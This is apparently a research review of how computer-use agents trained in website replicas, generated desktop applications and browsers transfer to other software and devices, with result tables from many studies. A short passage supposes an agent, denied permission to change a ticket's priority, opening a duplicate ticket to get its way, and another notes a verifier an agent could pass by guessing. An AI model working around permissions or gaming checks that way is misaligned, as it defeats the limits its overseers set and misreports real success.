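All these tests rely heavily on tasks that any visitor to a site could do. Bai and colleagues built WebGym from a set of tasks, about half of which come from a later version of the collection in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025). For the version described in that paper, a language model rejected 85% of a million sites as unsafe or unsuitable and wrote one task for each of the others. It received only each site's address, so it had no information about pages that require a login. WebGym's instructions also limit the agent to browsing and navigation.

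A recreated site could also include tasks that change records. Chae and colleagues labelled about a fifth of their 7,400 tasks hard, a level meant for tasks that need a login and substantial changes. But 28 of the 30 sample tasks they print only involve finding information. In one of the other two, the agent must save two products on the copy of Best Buy and report how many are on the saved list. The verifier checks only that the answer is "2", so an agent that saved nothing could pass by guessing. The food orders and bookings in Cao and colleagues' tasks do involve changes, but to a customer's own order, not to records that coworkers share.

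Training on public sites gives agents practice at the first half of many office tasks. To reassign the oldest payments bug in a ticket tracker, for example, an agent must first filter and sort a list to find it. Filtering and sorting errors made up 57.7% of the failures of OpenAI's Operator, the best agent that Xue and colleagues tested in 2025. An agent that gets better at filtering and sorting on shopping and travel sites should find the right ticket more often.

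The agent then has to change two fields, save them and leave everything else alone. On a public site, a wrong click usually wastes one step, so an agent can learn to explore by clicking whatever looks promising. In a help desk, exploring this way might send a customer an unfinished reply, and a reward based on the final answer does not discourage it.

Permissions add a difficulty that reading tasks rarely have. Suppose support staff can comment on a bug, but only a team leader can change its priority. An agent using a support account should report that the priority field is locked or ask the team leader to change it, not open a duplicate ticket with the priority it wants. An agent that has learned to keep trying until something works could easily open the duplicate. The CMS and GitLab parts of WebArena-Lite come closest to such software, and Llama's successes there rose from 2 to 11 out of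 67. Chae and colleagues don't report how many of those tasks required changing a record, or whether the agent was ever denied permission.

Their method of copying sites would also need more information to reproduce these rules. Screenshots show the coding agent what a page looks like to one user, but not which roles may edit a field, which changes need approval or what the server does when someone without permission tries to make a change. A replica built from them would probably let the agent being trained do things the real application forbids.

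## Training on desktop applications, tested on other desktop software

Desktop tests cover the part of office work that public websites mostly leave out, because a typical task ends with a changed document, setting or message. The usual test is OSWorld, which runs real applications on a virtual machine that researchers can reset. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) count 369 OSWorld tasks in nine applications and warn that high scores on narrow benchmarks reveal little about professional work.

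A high score on the OSWorld benchmark is evidence of transfer only if the agent trained in other software. *CUA-Gym* reports up to 72.6% on a revised version of OSWorld after reinforcement learning in 16 desktop and 94 mock web applications, but that score is evidence of transfer only to the extent that the 16 desktop applications differ from OSWorld's. Jin and colleagues excluded all of OSWorld's applications and trained a model only in desktop software that their coding agents had written.

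### 182 applications and their layouts

The 182 applications fall into twelve kinds: browsers, mail clients, chat applications, forums, code editors, text editors, spreadsheets, slide editors, image editors, PDF readers, music players and video players. Applications of the same kind offer much the same functions but differ in design.

Jin and colleagues measure how different two designs are by comparing their trees of windows, panels and controls, without the text, colours and fonts. The distance between trees *T*ᵢ and *T*ⱼ is

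*d*ᵢⱼ = min{1, TED(*T*ᵢ, *T*ⱼ) / max(|*T*ᵢ|, |*T*ⱼ|)}

Here |*T*| is the number of parts in a tree, and TED is the fewest parts one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one tree into the other. If the larger of two designs has 50 parts and turning one into the other takes 30 edits, the distance is 0.6. The researchers accept no smaller distance between any two variants. The diversity score of a set of designs is the average distance over all pairs, multiplied by 100.

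Jin and colleagues tested their design step by generating ten designs of each kind of software with it and ten without it. The average diversity score was 83.6 with the step and 4.9 without it, when the coding agents were told only that the ten layouts should differ. Every set of ten generated without the step contained at least one pair with identical trees. A developer who asks a coding agent for ten different ticket trackers will probably get nearly the same tracker ten times, with different colours.

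The score measures how much the designs vary, but there is no evidence yet that it predicts transfer. Jin and colleagues did not train a second model on the lookalike designs for comparison. They also give no score for real products, so we don't know whether 83.6 is more or less variety than an agent would encounter across five commercial spreadsheet programs.

Getting the applications to work took more effort than making them different from one another. A second model clicked through a fixed set of tests in each application and reported the failures, which the coding agents then repaired. The first versions passed 54.9% of their tests on average, and the third versions passed 91.5%. In a comparison on 36 applications, coding agents that were given the source code but not these reports did not improve the pass rate, which was 50.4% before their repairs and 48.8% after. The task writer then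 used only functions that had passed a test, so the agent rarely had to practise on functions that did not work. An average application took about four hours and $70.76 to make, roughly twenty times the cost of one of Chae and colleagues' recreated websites.

### From generated applications to real ones

Jin and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with supervised fine-tuning on 3,715 trajectories from the generated applications. The model attempted 244 OSWorld tasks in eight applications, three times each. The share it solved at least once (Pass@3) rose from 41.39% (101 tasks) to 56.97% (139 tasks). The gain is about 3.5 standard errors even if we treat the two scores as independent, so luck in the choice of tasks is very unlikely to explain it.

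The table gives Pass@3 by application. The last column shows results for a copy of the model trained on the same number of trajectories from OSWorld's own applications.

| Application | Tasks | Before training | After generated applications | After OSWorld's applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 46 | 28.26% | 58.70% | 54.35% |
| GIMP (images) | 26 | 53.85% | 84.62% | 84.62% |
| VS Code (programming) | 23 | 30.43% | 60.87% | 52.17% |
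| VLC (video) | 17 | 47.06% | 58.82% | 64.71% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 66.67% | 73.33% | 73.33% |
| LibreOffice Writer (text) | 23 | 56.52% | 65.22% | 69.57% |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 | 48.94% | 53.19% | 68.09% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 27.66% | 31.91% | 44.68% |
| All eight | 244 | 41.39% | 56.97% | 61.48% |

Chrome, GIMP and VS Code account for 29 of the 38 additional tasks. The three LibreOffice applications, which are closest to everyday office work, account for only six, although they make up almost half the test. In LibreOffice, the average score in a single run rose by 10.8 points, twice as much as Pass@3. In the other five applications, both measures rose by about 25 points. The model therefore seems mainly to have become more reliable at LibreOffice tasks it could already sometimes do, and to have also learned to do new tasks in the other five.

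This unevenness is some evidence that learning the format doesn't explain all of the improvement. The model clicks and types in the same format in every application, so better formatting alone should have helped about equally everywhere. But it may have helped less in Calc if the tasks there also require knowledge the model lacks. A comparison with a control model trained on unrelated trajectories would have been more informative.

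Jin and colleagues call OSWorld "strictly out-of-domain". The model did not train on OSWorld's applications, but it did train on the same kinds of software. The 182 generated applications fall into twelve kinds, and 121 of them belong to the eight kinds that match OSWorld's eight applications. When the researchers compared the generated software with lists of the real applications' functions, it covered all 49 major groups and 78.8% of individual functions. The test therefore measures transfer to a new application of a kind the model has already trained on. To test transfer to a new kind, they could have left every generated spreadsheet out of training and then tested the model in Calc.

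Some of the transfer may also have come from the model that demonstrated the tasks, rather than from the variety of the software. The paper names the GPT-5.5 judges that selected the trajectories but not the model that produced them. A model good enough to demonstrate the tasks was probably trained on the real Chrome and VS Code or on documentation about them, and may work in a generated browser much as it would in Chrome. Qwen3.5-9B could then have learned habits suited to Chrome from the demonstrations, whatever the generated browser looked like, which would still be useful to a developer.

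### Generated software against the real thing

The comparison with OSWorld's own applications shows how much an agent gains from practising in the software it is tested on. Jin and colleagues also trained a copy on both sets of trajectories. They tested every copy on OSWorld and on SoftwareGym-Bench, which has ten tasks in one generated application of each kind.

| Trajectories from | OSWorld, Pass@3 | OSWorld, single run | SoftwareGym-Bench, Pass@3 | SoftwareGym-Bench, single run |
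|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.39% | 28.40% | 25.83% | 14.44% |
| OSWorld's applications | 61.48% | 48.06% | 33.33% | 20.83% |
| Generated applications | 56.97% | 46.77% | 40.00% | 26.67% |
| Both | 58.61% | 47.10% | 47.50% | 32.50% |

Each copy of the model did better in the kind of software it was trained in, but on OSWorld the advantage was small. Training in generated software produced 78% of the Pass@3 gain that training in the real applications did, and 93% of the gain in single runs. The Pass@3 advantage from training in the real applications came entirely from LibreOffice, where the copy trained that way solved 14 more tasks than the other copy. It solved three fewer in the other five applications. Perhaps LibreOffice tasks depend more on knowing where to find functions in a particular product.

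In the other direction, training in OSWorld's applications raised scores on SoftwareGym-Bench only about half as much as training in the generated software did. The generated software probably had this advantage because it was so similar to the test applications, rather than because it was more varied. Jin and colleagues took the twelve test applications from their library of 182, do not say that they kept them out of training, and call the test "in-domain". The model trained on generated software may therefore have practised in the test applications themselves. Even if it didn't, the same coding model wrote the training and test applications in the same interface framework.

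For the copy trained in OSWorld's applications, though, all the generated software was new, and four of the twelve kinds (chat, forum, PDF and music) were absent from its training. Its Pass@3 rose from 16 to 24 of 80 tasks in the eight familiar kinds, and from 15 to 16 of 40 in the four unfamiliar kinds. Its single-run average in the unfamiliar kinds rose from 20.8% to 30.0%, but almost all of that gain came from ten tasks in one PDF reader. The test is small, but its results fit the expectation that skills carry over less well to a new kind of application.

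Adding generated trajectories to the real ones did not improve the OSWorld score. The combined copy solved 143 tasks, compared with 150 for the copy trained only in the real applications, a difference of about one standard error. Generated trajectories would probably add little to performance in the target applications if a developer already has thousands of real ones from them. On SoftwareGym-Bench, the combined copy did better than either of the others, but it also saw twice as many examples. A fair test of mixing would keep the number of examples the same and take half from each source. Jin and colleagues trained each copy only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs.

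A good OSWorld score does not guarantee skill in other desktop software. EvoCUA-8B, another small model trained for computer use, solved 138 of the 244 OSWorld tasks, almost as many as Jin and colleagues' model. On SoftwareGym-Bench it solved 23 of 120, fewer than the 31 that Qwen3.5-9B solved before training. EvoCUA-8B and Qwen3.5-9B have different origins, so this comparison can't establish that EvoCUA-8B learned habits tied to OSWorld. But it does show that testing an agent only on OSWorld could lead a developer to greatly overestimate its skill with other software.

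### Specialists and a generalist in the same five applications

An agent can practise in all the applications at once or master each one separately first. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches in *SEAgent* with UI-TARS-7B, a small model already trained to operate computers. They used five of OSWorld's applications: VS Code, GIMP, Impress, VLC and Writer.

In this method, a language model writes practice tasks for an application. It also keeps a guidebook to the application, which it extends after each phase so that it can set harder tasks. A judge model uses screenshots of each attempt to mark every step as right or wrong. Reinforcement learning then makes the right steps more likely, and a separate penalty discourages the wrong ones.

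Sun and colleagues first trained one agent in all five applications together. They then trained five specialists, one per application, and merged them into one agent. They did this by fine-tuning a fresh model on 3,500 successful trajectories from the specialists, then training it further with reinforcement learning in all five applications.

| Agent | Average success over five applications |
|---|---|
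| Before training | 11.3% |
| One agent, all five applications from the start | 30.6% |
| Five specialists, each in its own application | 32.2% |
| Merged agent, after fine-tuning only | 27.9% |
| Merged agent, after further reinforcement learning | 34.5% |
| Humans | 74.5% |

The merged agent did best in all five applications, but its lead over the directly trained agent was about five tasks out of 136 per run. It also benefited from the specialists' training, not just its own. Sun and colleagues do not compare the two approaches with equal amounts of training, so the directly trained agent might have caught up if it had trained for longer.

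All these scores measure mastery of the applications the agents were trained on. The practice tasks differ from OSWorld's, but the applications are the same, so the agents were tested only at the nearest of the four distances. The guidebook is plainly meant to build that mastery, since notes on VS Code's menus are useful mainly in VS Code. Sun and colleagues call the merged agent a generalist, but that label applies only to the five programs it was trained on. Testing the VS Code specialist in GIMP would have measured transfer, but the main results give each specialist's score only in its own application.

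The judge model did face unfamiliar software. It learned from about 860 evaluations by GPT-4o, all of attempts in Chrome. When Sun and colleagues tested it on professional and office applications, 69.3% of the attempts it judged successful had actually succeeded, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o and 23.5% for the same model before training. Much of this large gain may come from learning to handle the input format, because the untrained model did poorly with long series of screenshots and better when it saw only the last one.

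### Practice in one application, tests in five others

*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test missing from *SEAgent*, in which agents trained in one application are tested in others. The researchers used six applications: the three LibreOffice applications, Thunderbird, and two scientific programs, KAlgebra (for mathematics) and Celestia (for viewing the night sky). They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B in one application at a time and tested them in all six.

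The agent first explores the application. GPT-5 then writes 256 tasks for it, using documents from the web as material, and adjusts their difficulty to the agent's success rate after each of three rounds. Another model judges whether an attempt succeeded by comparing the application's state before and after the attempt and checking the screenshots. In a sample of 288 attempts, its verdicts matched those of human judges 93.7% of the time.

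The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with changes in percentage points and the change in the training application in brackets.

| Trained in | Impress | Calc | Writer | Thunderbird | KAlgebra | Celestia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 27.0 | 15.3 | 18.9 | 51.1 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Impress | (+12.2) | −1.3 | +6.0 | +13.4 | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Calc | +6.0 | (+8.9) | +7.6 | +11.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
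| Writer | +0.7 | +1.8 | (+11.2) | +17.8 | +3.2 | +5.1 |
| Thunderbird | +6.0 | −3.5 | +5.2 | (+28.9) | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| KAlgebra | +3.1 | +1.8 | +9.6 | +11.1 | (+17.2) | −2.0 |
| Celestia | −0.6 | −3.1 | −0.8 | +11.1 | +3.2 | (+8.1) |

Across both models, training raised the score by an average of 12.7 points in the application where the agent practised and by 3.6 points in each of the others. The gain in the other applications was more than a quarter of the gain in the practised one, compared with less than a tenth in Xi and colleagues' text games. This difference makes sense if desktop programs have more in common than a grid world and a shop. However, half of the total gain in the other applications comes from Thunderbird, which has only 15 test tasks. Without those tasks, the average gain is 2.2 points.

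Similarity between two applications was a surprisingly poor predictor of how much training on one helped with the other. Impress and Writer belong to the same office suite and share menus and dialogs, and training on Impress raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score in Writer by 6.0 points. Training on KAlgebra, which has almost nothing in common with a word processor, raised it by 9.6. For UI-TARS, Impress helped more than KAlgebra, raising the Writer score by 5.2 points compared with 1.2, so at least some of these differences must be noise or specific to one model.

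Calc is the clearest exception to the general improvement. Training on other applications changed the two models' Calc scores by between −3.5 and +1.8 points, with no gain on average, while training on Calc raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 8.9 points. Jin and colleagues' model also improved least in Pass@3 on Calc, although it had trained on generated spreadsheets. Spreadsheet work seems to need knowledge that an agent does not gain by learning to use windows and menus. A payroll system may well be similar, since it has its own concepts and calculations.

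Xue and colleagues suggest that their agents learned general ways of exploring, common interface conventions and how to avoid redundant actions. They compared the trained models and found that training in different applications had changed many of the same parameters, with an overlap of 35 to 45%. Training substantially changed only about a fifth of the parameters, so two random selections would overlap by about 20%. The overlap is greater than chance, but any reinforcement learning, including training on puzzles, might mostly change these same parameters. They did not train a control model on unrelated tasks to test this possibility.

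Losses were small. The largest was 4.1 points, for UI-TARS in Celestia after practice in Calc, equivalent to between one and two of Celestia's 33 tasks. The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-8B in five applications one after another, starting with Impress and ending with Writer. Its Impress score was 39.2% after the first stage, fell as low as 33.9% during the later stages, and finished at 37.3%. As in the text games, later training erased little of what the agent had learned. Its score in Thunderbird, the only application left out of the sequence, rose from 51.1% to 66.7%, but it had already reached 64.5% after training in Impress alone.

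### Software updates and a change of platform

A software upgrade also gives an agent something new to deal with. Xue and colleagues tested agents on the same tasks after four kinds of change: the latest version of LibreOffice, an old version with a very different interface, a move from Ubuntu to Windows, and a lower screen resolution. Success fell in every case, by as much as 51% of its original level.

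Three rounds of practice in the changed version of Calc then raised success rates by up to 145% after a version change or the move to Windows, and by up to 77% at the lower resolution. These gains are relative to low scores, as neither model solved more than 16% of Calc tasks even in the usual setting. An agent that lost 51% and then gained 145% would finish only 20% above its original level. When the software was unchanged, the same training raised the two models' Calc scores by 38% and 58%.

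Retraining an agent after a software update is affordable. Xue and colleagues put the cost for each application at about $30 for writing the tasks and $108 for judging the attempts, plus the use of eight large graphics processors. A company could retrain its agent after every major release if it had a copy of the new version in which the agent could practise safely.

These results show that agents are fragile and that practice can restore much of their lost performance, but not whether training in one version makes an agent worse at handling the next. As with Agarwal and colleagues' altered tools, the comparison with an untrained agent is missing. If training had raised the score by nine points in the old version and eight in the new, the agent would have learned something about spreadsheets, but if the gain had disappeared in the new version, it would have learned only the old version's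 layout.

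## Transfer between browser, desktop and phone

An agent that moves from Ubuntu to Windows still uses a mouse, a keyboard and much the same spreadsheet. An agent trained in a browser faces a bigger change when it has to use desktop programs or phone apps. Replicas of office software usually run in a browser, so developers need to know how much that training still helps on a desktop or phone.

An agent that learned to reassign tickets in a browser replica still has to read the screen, find the assignee field, plan its steps and check that the change took effect when it does the task in a phone app. But on the phone, a list that fitted on one page may take several swipes, the filters may be behind an icon, and a long press may replace a right click. On a desktop, the agent may have to bring a hidden window to the front, choose a folder in a file dialog or use a keyboard shortcut, and a browser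 replica gives it little practice at any of these. Scores should rise on every device if training mostly taught reading, planning and checking, but should rise little outside the browser if it mostly taught the layout of web pages.

### From ten replicas to live sites and phones

In *WebFactory*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, in settings that differed to varying degrees from its training. They used language models to build ten websites, including a shop, a hotel-booking site, an email client and a directory of companies. They then recorded OpenAI's computer-use model performing tasks on these sites, filtered the recordings and trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on them.

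They used GRPO, apparently on single actions rather than whole tasks. The model saw a screenshot from a recording and predicted the next action. Matching the recorded action, for example by clicking the right button, counted for 80% of the reward, and correct formatting counted for the other 20%.

The table compares GUI-R1-3B with the model before and after training. GUI-R1-3B is the same size, and other researchers trained it on human demonstrations from many more environments.

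| Test | What it scores | Before | After | GUI-R1-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training sites, operations | Whole tasks | 18.3% | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| Ten training sites, finding information | Whole tasks | 15.7% | 67.3% | 64.6% |
| Live Amazon | Whole tasks | 22.3% | 55.7% | 38.6% |
| Live Airbnb | Whole tasks | 18.7% | 51.2% | 35.2% |
| Live Booking | Whole tasks | 20.1% | 53.3% | 37.1% |
| GUI-Act-Web (websites) | Single actions | 55.6% | 84.2% | 76.3% |
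| OmniAct-Desktop | Single actions | Not reported | 73.9% | Similar |
| GUI-Odyssey (phones) | Single actions | 27.2% | 40.9% | 41.3% |

On the three live sites, with 30 tasks each, the average rose from 20.4% to 53.4%. Luck in the choice of tasks can't explain a gain of almost five standard errors. But Fan and colleagues chose these sites to match three of their replicas: a shop, a short-term rental site and a hotel site. The result is therefore good evidence that practice in a replica helps with a real product of the same kind in the same browser, but it doesn't show whether practice helps with a new kind of application.

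The model trained on the ten replicas led GUI-R1-3B by only about 3 points on those sites but by 16 on the live ones. This is odd, because its lead should be largest on the sites it was trained on. Fan and colleagues treat the larger lead as a sign of good transfer and don't discuss why the other is so small.

The last three tests in the table measure much less than the live ones. The model predicts one action from a recorded screen, and the test then shows the next recorded screen, whatever the model did. Mistakes can't build up, and the model never has to recover from one. If errors were independent, an agent that got 84.2% of its actions right would complete 42% of five-step tasks, while one that got 40.9% right would complete about 1%. Such tests can also mark a sensible action wrong because it differs from the recorded one. And they resemble the training exercise, so some of the gain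 is probably skill at predicting recorded actions.

Even by this lenient measure, the gain on phones was 13.7 points, about half the gain on websites. Most of it came from choosing the right kind of action, such as a click, a scroll or typing. The trained model chose the right kind 66.0% of the time, up from 38.4%. When it chose the right kind, the rest of the action was right in 62% of cases, down from 71% before training. Browser practice seems to have taught the model when to tap on a phone better than where to tap, and part of the improvement in when to tap may be format learning. The untrained model has no desktop score, so the 73.9% on desktop can't be read as a gain.

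### Browser practice in a much larger model

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar test with whole tasks and a model of 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. The reinforcement learning took place mostly in browsers, where the agent answered research questions by reading web pages as screenshots, carried out tasks on 690 websites, and played small games.

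After this training, scores rose from 83.7% to 88.2% on Online-Mind2Web, the test on live websites, and from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld's desktop tasks. On AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 phone apps, the score rose from 64.6% to 73.3%. The report gives the 4.5-point desktop gain as "nearly 10.5%", which is relative to the starting score. If the scores before and after training are treated as independent, the desktop and phone gains are each between 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors, so neither is strong evidence alone.

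The model had also encountered desktops and phones before. Its earlier training included all the data from two previous versions of UI-TARS, and the annotation system had separate settings for computers and phones. Browser practice may therefore have made the model more reliable at desktop and phone skills it already had. The final model also merges several specialist models, including some trained on games and system functions, so the gains may not come from browser practice alone.

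*InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that training on generated websites improved agents on OSWorld and on MobileWorld, a phone benchmark. These results are encouraging for a developer who has only browser replicas, but it is still unknown how much such training helps on an interface the model has never seen.

### Phones have their own habits

Training on several devices can also cause interference. *UI-MOPD* (2026) describes agents that, when learning desktop and phone work together, mix up the two platforms' conventions and get worse on one while learning the other. A desktop agent might, for instance, look for a right-click menu on a phone. The paper proposes using several teacher models to correct a single student model's own attempts. The student's score rose from about 33.9% to 38.2% on OSWorld and from about 7.7% to 12.0% on MobileWorld. Because the student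 learned from both platforms, these gains show that one model can have both sets of skills, but they don't show that skills from one platform transfer to the other.

Other developers also collect data from every platform they want their agents to use. *ScaleCUA* (2025) uses data from six platforms, including Windows, Android and the web. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) describes training on one family of devices at a time to keep learning stable.

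Familiarity with phones doesn't guarantee success in a new phone app either. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), eleven agents solved an average of 38.7% of tasks in AndroidWorld's own apps but 27.3% in other apps from the same ten categories, such as contacts and maps. All the agents tested did worse in the new apps. The drop may not be due to training, since the new apps may be harder to use. Still, UI-TARS-2's gain in AndroidWorld's 20 apps may not mean an equal gain in others.

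### From one operating system to another

Changing the operating system is a smaller step, and the earliest results were promising. *OpenCUA* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B on human demonstrations. The model scored 9.8% on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, after training on 7,000 Ubuntu demonstrations, and 18.5% after training on 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS. The paper concludes that data from another platform can help considerably and need not do harm. That is plausible, but the larger set also had 3,000 more Ubuntu demonstrations, which must account for some of the gain.

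Copies trained only on Ubuntu did better on OSWorld, while those trained only on Windows and macOS did better on WindowsAgentArena, a test with 154 Windows tasks. The difference was smaller on the Windows test, which includes several programs that OSWorld also uses. The researchers suggest that knowledge of an application carries over between operating systems even when the interface style differs. If so, the choice of applications in a company's catalogue would matter more than the choice of operating system.

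*HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on Linux to use both the screen and the command line, where an agent types commands instead of clicking. Its OSWorld score rose from 38.8% to 53.6%, but its WindowsAgentArena score rose only from 32.0% to 36.0%. The Windows gain is about six tasks, which is less than one standard error. The untrained model also had only the screen to work with. The trained agent did write commands for PowerShell, the Windows command line, although it had trained only on Linux commands. Chen and colleagues infer that it had learned when to use a command rather than memorising particular ones. The model presumably knew PowerShell from pretraining.

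Absolute scores have since risen far above those of 2025. *CUA-Master* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% on a revised OSWorld, 56.2% on WindowsAgentArena and 43.0% on MacOSWorld. It presents the Windows and macOS scores as generalisation across platforms, but they show transfer only if the training used no Windows or macOS data and the model scored lower on both benchmarks before that training.

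### Learning with commands, then working without them

An agent can do many office tasks either by clicking or by typing commands. Renaming 200 files is faster with one command than with 200 clicks, but checking whether a slide looks right requires the screen. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built environments that allow both clicking and commands, using 16 real desktop applications, eight of them from OSWorld. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 4,923 successful trajectories from a larger model, Kimi K2.5, and tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks, once with the screen alone and once with the command line as well.

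| Interface in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 21.7% (53 tasks) | 23.4% (57 tasks) |
| Screen and command line | 24.6% (60 tasks) | 40.2% (98 tasks) |

After training, the agent solved 38 more tasks when it could use commands and four more when it could not. The paper's headline gain of 16.8 points compares the trained model with commands to the same model without them, so it measures how much the agent depends on the command line rather than how much skill transferred to the screen. The screen-only gain was surprisingly small, given that the agent had practised in these same eight applications. One likely reason is that the demonstrations used commands for the steps that are tedious or difficult with a mouse, so the agent never practised those steps on screen. Its screen-only attempts did get shorter, averaging 39.6 steps instead of 58.6 out of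 a maximum of 60, but mostly because it stopped sooner without solving more tasks.

The skill transferred better to another set of tools. Shi and colleagues also tested the model on OSWorld-MCP, which adds 158 tools that an agent calls through MCP, the protocol CoreCraft uses. The model had never trained with that call format, yet it solved 70 of 244 tasks, up from 51 before training, a gain of about two standard errors. It also made the right decision about whether to use a tool 23.4% of the time, up from 10.7%. The applications were again familiar, so the experiment tests transfer to a new interface but not to new software.

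Chen and colleagues come closer to separating the two interfaces. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on demonstrations that used only commands, only the screen, or a mixture, and tested them on OSWorld:

| Demonstrations | OSWorld score |
|---|---|
| None, screen only in the test | 38.8% |
| None, both interfaces in the test | 18.4% |
| Commands only | 31.7% |
| Screen only | 43.2% |
| Mixture, including trajectories that switch between the two | 46.0% |

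The trained copies presumably had both interfaces in the test. If so, the copy trained only with commands scored 13 points higher than the untrained model did with both interfaces, but 7 points lower than the untrained model did with the screen alone. The command-trained copy may have used commands to solve its tasks, and Chen and colleagues don't report how it did when it could only click.

They also measured the effect of the action format. With the same trajectories, a copy that wrote its clicks and commands in one common format scored 46.0%, while a copy that used two separate tools scored 38.8%. This 7-point difference is as large as many of the gains researchers attribute to transfer. Scores also depend on test conditions. Shi and colleagues measured 21.7% for the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, while Jin and colleagues, in their study of generated desktop software, measured 28.4% on an OSWorld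 selection of the same size. Scores before and after training are therefore comparable only within one study.

### Tool calls and screens

The best sign that practice with tools can improve a model's use of the screen comes from a smaller experiment in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*. ByteDance's researchers trained one copy of the model to look up information both with the screen alone and with the screen plus extra system functions. They trained another copy with the screen alone, on the same total amount of data. The first copy did better on screen-only tasks, although it had half as much screen-only practice.

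The report shows this result only as curves of training reward, without scores on new tasks, and the agent used system functions in addition to clicking. Still, the result contrasts with the tiny screen-only gain that Shi and colleagues found. The type of work may explain the difference. An agent answering a research question has to decide what to look for next, and that decision is the same with either interface. But editing a document by mouse also involves operating controls, a step the agent can skip if it uses a command.

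None of these studies trains an agent only through tool calls and then tests it only on the screen, or the reverse, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such an experiment. The gains from CoreCraft and the generated tool environments may therefore not carry over to an agent that works from screenshots. A replica with both interfaces would make this fairly simple to test. A developer could train a vision-language model on the ticket tracker through function calls, then test it on new tickets using the mouse and compare it with the untrained model. An agent that had learned to look up a customer's contract before setting a priority should do so in either interface, even if it still had trouble finding the priority menu. Recording the order of its steps as well as its final score would show whether it had learned the work but not the controls.

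## Experiments that vary the number, depth and variety of the replicas

A developer who wants an agent to cope with unfamiliar software can build more replicas, make the existing ones support more of the real work, train the agent on many forms of a difficult interface control, or collect more trajectories in the replicas it already has. In *Echoverse*, published in July 2026, Pandya and colleagues tried versions of all four with one small model.

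### Twelve environments and one small model

Ten of the twelve environments replicate common types of application: email, calendar, team chat, a machine-learning platform, code hosting, banking, health-care billing, a forum, music streaming and holiday lodging. Some hold a lot of data. For example, the code-hosting replica has 81,000 issues, and the forum has 2.55 million comments from a public dataset. The other two each provide practice with one kind of control, date pickers in one and search filters in the other, on hundreds of small generated web pages.

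Coding agents built the replicas. They turned a description of the work into a list of checkable claims about the application's pages and data, then repaired the application until at least 95% of the claims held. Other agents wrote tasks from the database and confirmed that each was possible by reading the source code and clicking through the interface. GPT-5.4 then attempted the tasks, and Pandya and colleagues used the 21,009 trajectories that passed the verifier for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-9B.

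The baseline is better than most because the base model had already been given a few synthetic trajectories, enough to learn the browser's action format. The measured gains should therefore include less format learning than gains over an untouched model, though the full training may still have taught the model when to stop.

The average score rose from 36.5% to 67.1% over fourteen sets of test tasks. These sets differ in how much they can show about transfer:

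| Test tasks in | Sets | Base model | After training | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten trained replicas | 10 | 27.8% | 63.0% | 77.6% |
| Trained types of control | 2 | 68.0% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| New types of control | 2 | 48.4% | 68.1% | 88.8% |
| All | 14 | 36.5% | 67.1% | 80.7% |

Twelve of the fourteen sets use applications or control types from the training, so most of the headline gain is improvement on material the model had already practised. The other two sets hold out a type of control, but none holds out an application. Pandya and colleagues could have run a stricter test by training a copy of the model in eleven of their twelve environments and testing it in the one left out, such as the chat replica.

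### Depth, or longer tasks

Pandya and colleagues call a replica deep when an agent can complete every workflow that its tasks require through the interface, and each workflow leaves a change in the database that a verifier can check. Depth therefore depends on the tasks. A banking replica needs only the features that its transfers and bill payments use, with the balances and permissions they affect. A booking replica without a working field for the number of guests is shallow, however many pages it has. A deep replica also keeps its users' views consistent, so a meeting that one person cancels disappears from the other's calendar too.

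To test depth, the researchers chose Allrecipes and Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and datasets) from WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live public websites. They trained one copy of the base model on trajectories from shallow replicas of the two sites and another on trajectories from deep replicas, then tested both copies on the live sites.

| Live site | Base model | After shallow replicas | After deep replicas |
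|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

Both sites have few test tasks. Hugging Face has 37, so the gain there is about six tasks, or 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. The Allrecipes percentages are consistent with 40 tasks. If there were 40, the model solved two fewer after training in shallow replicas and two more after training in deep ones, and each change is about half a standard error. Across both sites, the copy trained in deep replicas solved ten more of the 77 tasks than the copy trained in shallow ones, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors, so deep training was probably better than shallow training. But the paper's claim that shallow replicas can be worse than no training at all rests on a difference of two Allrecipes tasks.

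It is also unclear whether depth caused the difference. Tasks in the shallow replicas were short and self-contained, while in the deep ones an early step changed the options available later. By the paper's definition, a replica that fully supports its tasks is deep even if those tasks are short. The experiment therefore mainly varied how much the steps of a task depend on one another, which is close to what Liu and colleagues call planning complexity. Tasks with more dependent steps also tend to be longer, so the deep replicas may have supplied more actions to imitate. The paper says only that the two sets of trajectories were of comparable size.

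The model may simply have learned from the deep replicas to stop repeating actions that had no effect, as the agent trained on live websites in *WebGym* did. That would fit the Hugging Face results, where the number of tasks on which the model ran out of steps fell from 15 to 9 and the number of successes rose by the same amount.

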